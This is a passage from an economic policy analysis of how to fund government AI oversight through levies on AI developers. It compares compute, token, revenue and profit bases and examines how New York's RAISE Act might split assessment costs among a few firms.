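Quarterly sales lead to a similar estimate. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter in a filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's sales were $10 billion, according to an unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Four such quarters would bring in about $108 billion, so $110 billion is a fair working figure for the two companies' combined annual revenue. It leaves out developers such as Google and Meta, which mix AI with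 search, advertising and other products. Better figures should follow now that Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), though OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

A levy on past revenue would raise much less than one on the current annual run rate. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous twelve months, or about $35 billion in total. That is about half its current pace of $68 billion a year. A levy on the previous calendar year's revenue, which GAAIA uses to decide which developers count as large, would lag even further. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so a 0.1% levy due in 2026 would have raised $4.6 million from the company, compared with $68 million at its current pace.

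Capital spending by the large cloud and technology companies is a much bigger base. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined 2026 forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, the same range as EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The midpoint of $730 billion is more than six times the two developers' revenue. But this spending includes ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. A levy on both bases would also charge some of the same computing twice, because Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over the coming years.

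### The rate that would cover each cost

A 0.1% levy on revenue of $110 billion would raise $110 million. At 3%, the rate Amodei once suggested, it would raise $3.3 billion. Across the wider revenue range of $105–135 billion, the levy would raise $105–135 million at 0.1% and $3.2–4.1 billion at 3%, so the confusion over OpenAI's revenue makes little difference to the choice of rate. A 0.1% levy on capital spending would raise $730 million, and a 0.01% levy would raise $73 million.

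The table turns the calculation round and shows the rate that each purpose would need.

| Purpose | Cost per year | Rate on $110 billion of revenue | Rate on $730 billion of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 budget | $10 million | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $75 million | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| CAISI under GAAIA | $100 million | 0.09% | 0.014% |
| Enlarged CAISI, with set-up | $98–210 million | 0.09–0.19% | 0.013–0.029% |
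| Grants at twenty times the UK fund | $125 million | 0.11% | 0.017% |
| One public supercomputing facility | $280–420 million | 0.25–0.38% | 0.04–0.06% |
| Cluster with a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget | $2.5 billion | 2.3% | 0.34% |

A very low rate would be enough to fund oversight. A levy that paid for even the most expensive version of the enlarged centre would add less than 20 cents to a $100 bill for AI services if the developers passed on the whole charge. The enlarged centre, the bigger grant fund and one supercomputing facility would together cost up to $755 million a year, or 0.7% of revenue. A rate near 3% makes sense only if the government also wants a very large public cluster or has a purpose outside safety, such as supporting displaced workers.

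The difference matters to companies that are still losing money. Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A 0.1% levy on that quarter's revenue would have added $17 million to the loss, and a 3% levy would have added $509 million, nearly doubling it.

### How fast could governments spend the money well?

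A levy can raise money faster than an agency can hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The Federation of American Scientists proposes recruiting 80 to 150 technical staff between 12 and 18 months after the start, and expects full capacity only after that. A levy could still be useful in the first year, because the secure computing facility takes a long time to build and needs money early. The income could pay for construction first and salaries later.

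A 3% levy would raise far more than such an agency could absorb. The memo's upper estimate works out at about $1 million a year for each technical employee, including computing and support. At that ratio, $3.3 billion would pay for about 3,200 technical staff, compared with Anthropic's entire workforce of about 5,300. Few people have the right skills, and training more takes years. In the short run, much of the extra money would probably raise the pay of existing specialists or draw them away from the companies' own safety teams. The public might still benefit if more of them worked independently, but total safety research would grow much less than the budget.

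Better pay would not remove every obstacle to hiring, either. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI, according to Transformer. GAAIA would give the centre special authority to hire technical experts, which could help with salaries and delays but would do little to reassure candidates who fear being dismissed for political reasons.

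Grants face a similar limit. If a tenth of the $3.3 billion went to projects at the Challenge Fund's maximum of about $250,000, the government would have to choose about 1,320 projects a year. Larger grants would reduce the number, but each would need closer review. A research field can grow to that size over time, so these figures are a reason to raise spending in steps, not to stop at 25 projects.

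A government can spend large sums more quickly on computing power, since it can buy chips or rent capacity without first training anyone. But Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A public programme would compete for the same supply with far less money.

### A fixed rate or a fixed budget

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI sector would give oversight a steady source of revenue. Anthropic's accounts suggest that a fixed rate would be anything but steady. A 0.1% levy would have raised the following amounts from the company:

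| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Yield at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $41,000 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $386,000 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $4.6 million |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $33 million |

No agency could plan its staffing around such a series. If Anthropic reaches the $190–200 billion of revenue it projects for 2028, the same rate would raise at least $190 million from that company alone, whether or not the overseers had more work.

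The yield could also fall. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from more than 140% to about 47% in the third quarter, and OpenAI has been cutting prices. If the two companies' combined revenue halved to $55 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $55 million, less than the lowest estimate for running the enlarged CAISI. The need for oversight would probably not halve, because customers would still be using the models. Raising $155 million a year after such a fall would require a rate of 0.28%. At today's revenue, that rate would raise about $310 million, and the government would need rules for saving or refunding the surplus.

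With a fixed budget, lawmakers choose the sum to be raised, and the rate changes with revenue. A budget of $100 million equals 0.09% of revenue at $110 billion, 0.18% if revenue halves and 0.045% if it doubles. The agency knows its income in advance, and the rate stays low enough for the companies to bear the variation easily. Lawmakers must separately decide how to divide the sum among a handful of firms.

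A fixed budget can go out of date. CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million for three years while the models it tests became far more capable. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Government Accountability Office review the enlarged centre's size and results after three years, and a levy law could use the same review to reset the budget. The law could also cap the rate to protect the companies in a crash. With a 0.5% cap, the levy would still raise the full $100 million unless combined revenue fell below $20 billion.

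Whether a fixed budget or a percentage of revenue is better depends on what the money is for. A fixed budget suits the testing centre, because an agency that loses half its income has to dismiss people it spent years finding. A percentage of revenue is easier to defend for a large public computing cluster, provided the programme can carry unspent money from one year to the next. The programme can buy fewer chips in a bad year, and how much computing outside researchers need depends partly on how much the developers use, which tends to grow with their revenue.

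## Should the levy fall on compute, tokens, revenue or profit?

Even if lawmakers fix the budget in advance, they have to choose a base, because it determines each company's share, which can vary widely. For example, two imaginary developers, A and B, each sell $40 billion of AI services a year. A spends $30 billion on compute and loses money, while B spends $10 billion on compute and makes a $15 billion profit.

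| Levy | A owes | B owes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of compute spending | $300 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| 0.5% of revenue | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| 5% of profit | Nothing | $750 million | $750 million |

The compute and revenue levies raise the same total, but A pays three-quarters of the compute levy and half of the revenue levy. A pays no profit levy. Raising $400 million from profit would take a rate of about 2.7%, and B would still pay all of it.

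With a charge per token, what A and B each pay also depends on their prices. If A charges an average of $2 per million tokens and B charges $10, A sells five times as many tokens for the same revenue. A charge of about 1.7 cents per million tokens would raise $400 million, and A would pay $333 million of it.

### Compute

Lawmakers could measure compute in operations, chip-hours or spending, and their choice would affect how much the levy raises as hardware improves. Suppose a new chip does twice as much work per hour as the old one and costs 1.5 times as much per hour to rent. A charge per operation would raise as much as before from the same training run. A charge per chip-hour would raise half as much, because the run would need half as many chip-hours, and a percentage of spending would raise three-quarters as much, because the run would cost 25% less.

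Compute use is well recorded when a developer rents its chips. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who argue for token taxes in *Position*, note that the big cloud companies already log how much compute their customers use and whether a job is training or inference (running a finished model to answer users). A developer that owns its data centres holds the records itself, so a tax office would have to check them against chip purchases and electricity bills.

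A levy on purchases of data-centre compute would cover both training and inference, but Faivre and Cen point out that a large firm could avoid it by building its own data centres. Lawmakers could extend the levy to internal use. Because a company doesn't pay itself a market price, Faivre and Cen think this version would only make sense as a fixed sum per unit of compute.

Owners and renters of computing may also owe the levy at different times. At a 1% rate, a developer that rents $6 billion of computing a year would owe $60 million a year. One that buys $30 billion of chips to last five years would owe $300 million at once if the levy applies to purchases. If it applies to depreciation, the yearly loss of value that accountants record, the buyer would owe $60 million a year, the same as the renter.

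A levy on training alone would be closer to the risks that frontier AI laws address, but training is hard to separate from inference. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, which means much of the computing resembles ordinary use. A developer could also shift computing from training to inference by training a smaller model and letting it run longer on each answer. Faivre and Cen add that a levy on any form of training may push smaller companies to use models off the shelf when adapting them would give better results.

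A levy on compute could also fall on computing that has nothing to do with AI. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht asks whether taxable compute would include a chip that renders a video game, a laptop running code or a phone correcting its owner's spelling. He expects firms to relabel their computing if the definition is narrow, and a broad definition to cover everything with a processor. Exemptions for medicine, climate models or national security would each attract lobbyists.

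His objection is much stronger against a universal levy than a targeted one. A targeted levy could count compute only at companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would exclude laptops and phones. The problem remains for companies such as Google and Meta, whose data centres also run search, advertising and video. A tax office would have to accept the companies' own split between AI and other computing, set the split itself, or tax all of it.

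Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center, warn that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Irwin and colleagues make the same point about inference. In their example, a developer improves its model so that writing the code for a website takes half as many operations. The customer gets the same website and the same 1,000 tokens, but a tax on operations falls by half.

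The total tax base has not shrunk so far, because developers have used the savings from efficiency to do more. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure more than quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026. Efficiency is a more serious problem for a corrective levy, because a developer that finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the compute would pay half the levy.

### Tokens

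Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge on the use of a model at the point of sale. At 10%, a developer that bills $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. This is a levy on one kind of revenue, and a tax office could check much of it from invoices. Several of the politicians and investors who favour token taxes would instead charge a fixed sum per token, so the tax owed would depend only on the number of tokens.

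A levy of 50 cents per million tokens equals 5% of the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens, and 125% of the price of one that costs 40 cents. Cheap models are usually less capable, so the levy is heaviest, relative to price, where the case for oversight is probably weakest.

A fixed charge also becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall, even if nobody votes to raise it. A percentage levy stays the same share, but it raises less per token. If competition cut the price of the expensive model from $10 to 40 cents, customers would have to buy 25 times as many tokens for the levy to raise the same amount.

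Tokens are not a standard unit, either. The same sentence can produce different token counts in different languages or with different tokenizers, the programs developers use to split text into tokens. If a document comes to 1,000 tokens in English and 2,000 in another language, a levy with a fixed rate per token would charge twice as much for the second version.

Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different model families and languages. They worry less about tokenizers, because the tax would reward developers for splitting text into fewer tokens, which saves energy. But a levy that has to pay inspectors' salaries would lose revenue this way, since a developer that fits the same text into half as many tokens halves its bill.

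Developers could also misreport the count, because only they see the whole process that produces an answer. Irwin and colleagues describe several methods. Because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one valid way, a developer can bill customers for a long count and report a short one. It can secretly use a cheaper model than the one it claims to use. It can also omit reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models generate before the final answer, which an outside auditor may never see.

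Their remedy is a three-stage audit. The compute provider, the company whose machines run the model, would carry it out and report the amount owed to the government.

1. *Black-box audit.* The provider logs token use without looking inside the model, and the tax office compares the logs with the developer's own report.
2. *Norm rate.* If nobody can verify the count, the developer pays for the average number of tokens that its type of model uses per request. An independent commission keeps the averages up to date. The idea comes from the taxation of oil-rich states such as Norway.
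3. *White-box audit.* If the norm rate also fails, the law obliges the developer to show outside auditors how the model generates its answers.

Suppose the norm for a type of model is 2,000 tokens per request, and a developer reports 1.2 trillion tokens for 1 billion requests. At the second stage, it would pay the levy on 2 trillion tokens. The norm limits what a developer can gain by under-reporting, but an honest developer with unusually concise models would pay too much unless it could appeal.

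Irwin and colleagues rate token taxes as highly auditable when they compare them with other taxes on automation, but they also call the first two stages unsolved problems. Their rating therefore describes what further research might make possible. For now, enforcement would depend on white-box audits, which companies resist because they expose trade secrets.

The scheme also relies on the compute provider being independent of the developer. Google develops models and runs them in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would place the same duties on a company that does both, so Google would be checking itself. Anthropic rents computing, but it is such a large customer of Amazon and Google that neither would be a disinterested auditor.

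A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no outside provider. Irwin and colleagues leave this as a research problem. They suggest monitoring chips directly and keeping an international register of advanced chips, but that would be an expensive system to build for a small levy. A targeted levy could leave these companies out, although some business would then move from paid services to open models.

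The larger gap, according to Faivre and Cen, is that a token levy mostly misses the training of new models. A developer could spend a year training a powerful model, use it only inside the company and owe no levy on sales. A levy on access to outside models also gives customers a reason to build their own, though Faivre and Cen expect few ordinary companies to do so if the rate is low.

### Revenue

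Revenue is the easiest base to check, because company accounts, customers' invoices and existing sales tax returns record it. Deciding which revenue comes from AI is harder.

A software company might sell an office package for $20 a month, or $30 with an AI assistant. The assistant then seems to bring in $10. If the company reprices the basic package at $28 and the assistant at $2, customers who want both still pay $30, but the revenue subject to an AI levy falls by 80%. The government could prevent this by charging the levy on the full $30, but it would then also be taxing the ordinary office software.

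Faivre and Cen expect firms to relabel as much of their activity as they can as non-AI. One of their solutions is to tax any firm that advertises an AI product. This would save officials from writing a technical definition and discourage companies from exaggerating how much AI they use. It would work best on companies that need the AI label to attract investors. An established software company could probably drop the label and keep its customers.

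A revenue levy does not cover internal use. A developer that uses its own model to write software, or to choose which advertisements people see, may earn a great deal from it without selling any AI. Representative Casar's bill is meant to close this gap with its alternative calculation, which puts a market value on all the tokens a company processes.

Companies could also manipulate transfer prices, the prices that one part of a corporate group charges another. If a developer sells access to its model to a sister company for $1 billion, and the sister company resells it to the public for $10 billion, a 0.5% levy on the developer alone would raise $5 million instead of $50 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by counting only the whole group's sales to outside customers. They would also need a rule for sales through a marketplace. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a developer's model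 and keeps $20, the developer's accounts may show revenue of $100 or $80, depending on which company counts as the seller.

A universal revenue levy can tax the same work several times. Suppose a cloud company sells $50 of computing to a developer, which sells $100 of model access to an app maker, which charges its customer $160. A 1% levy on each sale comes to $3.10, or 1.9% of the final price. A single company that did all three jobs would owe only $1.60, so the levy rewards mergers. Value-added taxes avoid this by letting each business subtract the tax already paid on its purchases. The three companies would then owe 50 cents, 50 cents and 60 cents, the same $1.60 total as the single company.

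A levy on five developers largely avoids double charging, because the app maker owes nothing. Some would remain where one liable company buys computing from another, but the law could let the buyer deduct those purchases.

Efficiency gains affect a revenue levy differently from a compute levy. If a developer halves the computing behind each answer and keeps its prices the same, it owes the same revenue levy. The levy raises less only if the developer passes the savings on to customers and they don't buy enough extra to offset the lower prices. The levy's weakness is that it ignores costs. Firm A owes $200 million despite losing money, while firm B owes the same amount, which is 1.3% of its profit.

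### Profit

Profit is revenue minus costs, and companies already report it for corporate income tax. Companies that are losing money owe nothing under a profit levy, which eases the burden on them but makes the levy a poor way to fund oversight now. Anthropic, for example, would have paid nothing for the third quarter of 2026, when it made a loss. Developers tend to lose money while they spend heavily on new, more capable models, so the funding could disappear when inspectors have the most work.

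Companies also have more ways to reduce a levy on profit than one on revenue. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinational companies already lower their taxes by transferring intangible assets to affiliates and loading parts of the business with debt. A company with AI and non-AI businesses could also assign more of its shared costs to AI to reduce the profit subject to the levy. Faivre and Cen mention separate reporting of AI profits and a rule that companies keep AI activities in a dedicated subsidiary as possible remedies. But if Google had such a subsidiary, it would still need to set prices for the data centres the subsidiary used and for every improvement the subsidiary made to Google's search engine, so there would still be disputes over transfer prices.

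Many economists nevertheless favor one kind of profit tax, a tax on rents. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish the normal return, which is the minimum investors require, from rents, which are any return above that. Investments that are worthwhile without a tax remain worthwhile when only rents are taxed. In theory, a government can tax only rents by using a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct investment immediately but doesn't let them deduct interest.

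Suppose investors require a return of 10%, and a developer invests $30 billion this year and gets $33 billion back next year. Under a 5% cash-flow tax, the government refunds $1.5 billion now and collects $1.65 billion next year. At 10% interest these amounts cancel out, so the normal return bears no tax. If the developer gets $45 billion back instead, the government collects $2.25 billion. The additional $600 million is 5% of the $12 billion above the normal return.

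Korinek and Lockwood point out that this works only if the government treats gains and losses alike. If firm A lost $5 billion, the government would pay it $250 million, so a law meant to fund inspectors would start by paying the companies they inspect. Congress could instead let companies carry losses forward with interest and deduct them from later profits, but then the revenue might take years to arrive. Gordon and Patel raise the same concern about windfall taxes in general.

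High profits can also be a reward for risk. If ten companies each invest $10 billion, nine might lose everything while one gets back $110 billion. The survivor seems to have made a $100 billion windfall, but investors as a group put in $100 billion and got back $110 billion, a normal 10% return. A heavy tax on the winner would have made the whole set of investments unattractive.

The Windfall Clause is a voluntary plan for profits on a far larger scale. Under this proposal, from O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, AI companies would sign a binding promise, before they had any serious prospect of enormous profits, to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on the company's profits as a share of world output:

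| Band of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of profit in that band that the company gives |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, for a total of $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

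*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) defines profits as income before income tax and suggests 1% of world output as a rough threshold for a windfall. Its illustrative schedule starts lower, with a 1% rate on profits above 0.1% of world output. World output is now above $100 trillion a year, so a company would need more than $100 billion of annual profit to owe anything. Firm B, with its $15 billion, would owe nothing. The clause is a form of insurance against extreme concentration of wealth, and it cannot pay for a testing centre now.

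O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax may be better overall. They defend the clause as easier to start, because it needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority. They also see it as a way to spend the money across borders. However, they worry that companies would avoid it through contractual loopholes and strategic accounting. A legislature could make the bands compulsory, but it would face the same accounting problem.

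The top band would also take part of normal returns. If the clause and a 25% corporate tax both applied to pre-tax profit, a project that earns 20% before tax would keep 5%. This is half the 10% that O'Keefe and colleagues use as the approximate cost of capital for internet software companies.

### The case against taxing inputs

The main theoretical objection to a compute levy comes from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should raise money by taxing final consumption and avoid distorting firms' choice of inputs, such as compute. The conditions include competitive markets and a government that can freely tax consumption and tax away pure profits.

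Suppose a business can do a job with $100 of computing or $103 of clerical work. A 5% tax on computing raises the cost of computing to $105, so the business hires the clerks. Society uses $3 more of real resources for the same result, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would have raised money without changing how the business made it.

Korinek and Lockwood apply this result to AI. They class compute as reproducible capital, equipment that people can make more of, and warn that taxing it discourages investment. In *The future of tax policy*, a plain-language version of their argument, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing compute to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They support a token tax only on final consumers. A person who pays for a chatbot would owe the tax, but a factory or research laboratory that uses the same model would not. Irwin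 and colleagues accept this limit and would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another.

Their advice also depends on timing. In their first stage, which may already have begun, AI takes over more of people's work but humans still do most of the consuming. For this stage, they recommend that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes and keep compute taxes as a secondary option. In a second, hypothetical stage, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it themselves, for example to build more data centres. Consumption taxes would miss that share, so governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. Korinek discloses an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic and says the company had no input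 into the analysis.

Albrecht goes further in Economic Forces and opposes a compute tax of any size. Besides Diamond and Mirrlees, he relies on 1980s theory that advises against taxing capital, because investors then build less of it and workers' wages fall. He also suggests that computing may benefit people who don't pay for it, as when one company's experience makes chips cheaper for everyone. If so, the right policy might be a subsidy, although he distrusts such arguments and doubts that anyone could design the subsidy well. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also stresses the difference between taxing final users and taxing computing equipment.

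Albrecht seems to overstate how much the cost of a compute tax compounds along the supply chain. He compares it to a 10% tariff on car parts, which he says can become an effective tax of 30% on the car. In the earlier chain of three companies, a 1% charge on the $50 of computing adds 50 cents to the cost of a $160 service. Even if every company kept its percentage profit margin and all of its other costs also rose by 1%, the final price would rise by only 1%. A universal levy on revenue would grow beyond its own rate because the government would collect it again at each sale, whereas it would collect a single charge on compute only once.

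The theory is a sound guide for replacing a large part of a government's payroll taxes, but a weaker one for designing a levy to fund oversight. Korinek and Lockwood study taxes as a source of revenue and leave aside taxes that discourage harm, including existential risk. They also recognise that taxes on capital can play a supporting role when a government cannot collect enough from consumption, and the United States has no broad federal consumption tax. Another exception is that a tax on companies with monopoly profits can be efficient. The 1971 model assumes a competitive market, which a market of five developers is not.

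Taxing only final consumers, as they advise, would also create practical problems. Albrecht observes that a token tax with a business exemption is just a sales tax on consumer AI services. A developer that sold only to banks and armies would owe nothing, however dangerous its models were. The smaller tax base would also require a higher rate. If consumers accounted for a quarter of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of $110 billion, raising $100 million would require a 0.36% levy on consumer revenue, compared with 0.09% on all revenue.

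### How much harm would a very low charge do?

The main reply to Albrecht's argument uses a point he makes himself, that the deadweight loss from a tax grows with the square of the rate. This loss is the benefit that disappears when the tax stops people from making worthwhile purchases. A rate ten times lower therefore does about a hundred times less damage. In the example of the clerks, a 1% charge would raise the cost of computing to $101. The business would still choose computing over clerical work costing $103, and the government would collect $1.

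The table applies the standard formula, half the square of the levy rate multiplied by the value of sales, to revenue of $110 billion. It assumes that developers pass the full levy on to customers, who buy 1% less for each 1% rise in price.

| Rate | Yield | Deadweight loss | Loss per $100 raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $110 million | $55,000 | 5 cents |
| 3% | $3.2 billion | $50 million | $1.55 |
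| 30% | $23 billion | $5 billion | $21 |

At a rate of 0.1%, the loss is negligible, and so is the difference between a theoretically good base and a bad one. Albrecht's objection that a compute tax would raise too little is also unpersuasive here, because he has in mind a basic income for the whole population, which would cost far more than a testing centre.

The formula leaves out effects on third parties, which don't shrink with the square of the rate. At 0.1%, customers would buy $110 million less of AI services. If each dollar of those services brought other people 20 cents of benefit, the public would lose $22 million, or $20 for every $100 raised. If each dollar instead caused 20 cents of harm, the levy would prevent $22 million of harm. Nobody has a reliable figure for these effects, and a low rate limits the possible damage but doesn't rule it out.

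The cost of measuring the base doesn't fall with the rate either. Irwin and colleagues expect their audits to be expensive, but cheap compared with the tax revenue that governments could lose if AI replaces workers. That comparison is fair for a tax that might one day replace payroll taxes, but if a levy raised $100 million, an audit system that cost $20 million a year would use up a fifth of the proceeds, and the companies would have their own costs on top. At that size, a levy on sales to outside customers is much easier to justify than one on tokens, because the companies' accountants already count those sales.

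## How should the bill be divided when only a few firms pay?

New York will probably be the first government to charge frontier developers for their own supervision. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and makes large developers pay for the state office that administers it. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a supermarket chain's sales would count towards the revenue threshold for an AI laboratory it owned. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

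### What New York's law leaves open

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers, to charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. Pro rata means in proportion, but the section does not specify in proportion to what. DFS could use revenue, computing power, the number of frontier models each firm has or the hours its staff spend on each firm. It might even argue for equal shares, though that would stretch the meaning of "pro rata".

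After the legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, renegotiated it and replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The new version also added the assessment, which, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) points out, was in neither the earlier versions nor California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

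Section 1429 lets the new office write rules to fill the gap. DFS has set deadlines for the quarterly risk summaries that developers must file, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But by late November 2026, about five weeks before the Act takes effect, DFS had apparently not published a method for dividing the cost.

The bill is small so far. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million, which covers computer systems and staff. That is just under 0.01% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee only on 21 September.

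Developers may not be billed for some of the state's other spending on AI oversight. The attorney general is hiring for a separate unit to pursue violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and section 1428 is unclear on whether developers must pay for the unit's work. A new centre at Binghamton University will help review the companies' safety frameworks, but it has its own $55 million in donations and capital, The Paypers reports.

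DFS has experience running assessments. It is funded entirely by charges to the more than 3,000 firms it regulates, with no money from the state's general fund, according to a document from the New York State Assembly. Having so many payers makes the job easier. If one of 3,000 equal payers closes, each of the others owes 0.03% more, compared with 25% more if one of five closes.

Section 1428 is also oddly lenient on firms that pay late. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, but for an unpaid assessment it can levy only "an amount equal to the assessments owed". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine interprets those words as recovery of the debt in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If that is right, a developer loses little by waiting. A stronger sanction bars large developers from operating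 a frontier model in New York without paying their share, but a governor might hesitate to shut down a popular chatbot over a few million dollars.

### How each firm's bill depends on its rivals

Suppose DFS chose revenue, which the Act already uses to decide which developers are large. If the budget is B, one firm's revenue is r and the revenue of all the paying firms together is R, the firm's bill is:

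B·r/R

A firm with a quarter of the revenue pays a quarter of the budget. The average rate, B/R, is the same for everyone.

The difference from an ordinary percentage levy appears when sales change. An extra dollar of sales adds a dollar to r, which by itself would raise the firm's bill by B/R. But the dollar also adds to R, and a larger R lowers the rate on everything the firm was already selling. That saving is B·r/R². If s is the firm's share of total revenue, r/R, the saving can also be written as (B/R)·s. The marginal rate, meaning the net addition to the bill from one more dollar of sales, is therefore:

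B/R − (B/R)·s = (B/R)(1 − s)

A firm with half of all revenue has a marginal rate half its average rate. A sole payer would have a marginal rate of zero, because it would owe B however much it sold.

Because the budget is fixed, any increase in one firm's bill lowers the other firms' bills. For each dollar the growing firm adds to the levy base, a rival's bill falls by B/R times the rival's own share. The rivals' shares add up to 1 − s, so together they save (B/R)(1 − s), which equals the increase in the growing firm's bill.

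### Three ways to divide $100 million

The next table divides a budget of $100 million among five invented firms. Alder and Birch sell only AI. Cedar, Elm and Fir belong to groups with large businesses in other fields.

| Firm | AI revenue | Whole-group revenue | Equal shares | Split by AI revenue | Split by group revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $50 billion | $50 billion | $20 million | $50 million | $10 million |
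| Birch | $30 billion | $30 billion | $20 million | $30 million | $6 million |
| Cedar | $10 billion | $300 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $60 million |
| Elm | $8 billion | $100 billion | $20 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| Fir | $2 billion | $20 billion | $20 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $500 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Equal shares are the easiest to calculate, but they burden the smallest developer most. Fir would pay 1% of its AI revenue and Alder 0.04%. Equal shares also reward mergers. If Elm and Fir combined, the merged firm would be one of four payers and owe $25 million, down from the $40 million the two paid separately. A split by revenue avoids this because the merged firm's revenue is the sum of the two.

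Splitting the bill by AI revenue charges every firm 0.1%, but someone must separate AI sales from the rest of Cedar's business, which gives Cedar opportunities to relabel them. Splitting it by group revenue avoids this problem, and DFS will need each group's total anyway to apply the $500 million test. However, Cedar then pays three-fifths of the bill with only a tenth of the AI sales, and could fairly complain that its other businesses were paying for the supervision of Alder's models. The complaint would be more about principle than money, since at New York's present budget Cedar would owe about $6.2 million on revenue of $300 billion.

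When only one firm grows, the formula raises its bill by less than an ordinary levy would and lowers the other firms' bills. If Alder's AI revenue rises by half to $75 billion, an ordinary 0.1% levy would cost it another $25 million. Under the assessment, total revenue is now $125 billion and the rate falls to 0.08%, so Alder's bill rises by only $10 million, to $60 million. Birch's bill drops from $30 million to $24 million although its revenue hasn't changed, and the other three firms save $4 million between them.

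Firms therefore have a reason to check each other's accounts. If Alder reported $40 billion of AI revenue instead of $50 billion, it would save about $5.6 million, and its rivals would pay it instead, including $3.3 million from Birch. The regulator might not notice, because it would still collect its full $100 million. Under an ordinary percentage levy, the treasury would lose the money and Birch would have no reason to care. DFS could use this incentive by publishing the revenue figures used to calculate the bills, or at least by letting the payers' auditors inspect them.

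All three methods share a weakness that appears when a firm drops out. Suppose Alder leaves the state or fails, and the budget stays at $100 million.

| Firm | Equal shares | Split by AI revenue | Split by group revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $25 million | $60 million | $6.7 million |
| Cedar | $25 million | $20 million | $66.7 million |
| Elm | $25 million | $16 million | $22.2 million |
| Fir | $25 million | $4 million | $4.4 million |

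When a firm leaves, each remaining firm's bill is its old bill divided by 1 − s, where s is the share of the budget that the departing firm paid. Bills therefore rise most when the firm that paid the most leaves. Alder paid half of the budget when the levy was based on AI revenue, so its departure doubles the other firms' bills. It paid a tenth when the levy was based on group revenue, so the other bills rise by only 11%. Group revenue is not always the steadier basis, though. If Cedar left instead of Alder, the remaining bills would rise by 150% on group revenue and by 11% on AI revenue.

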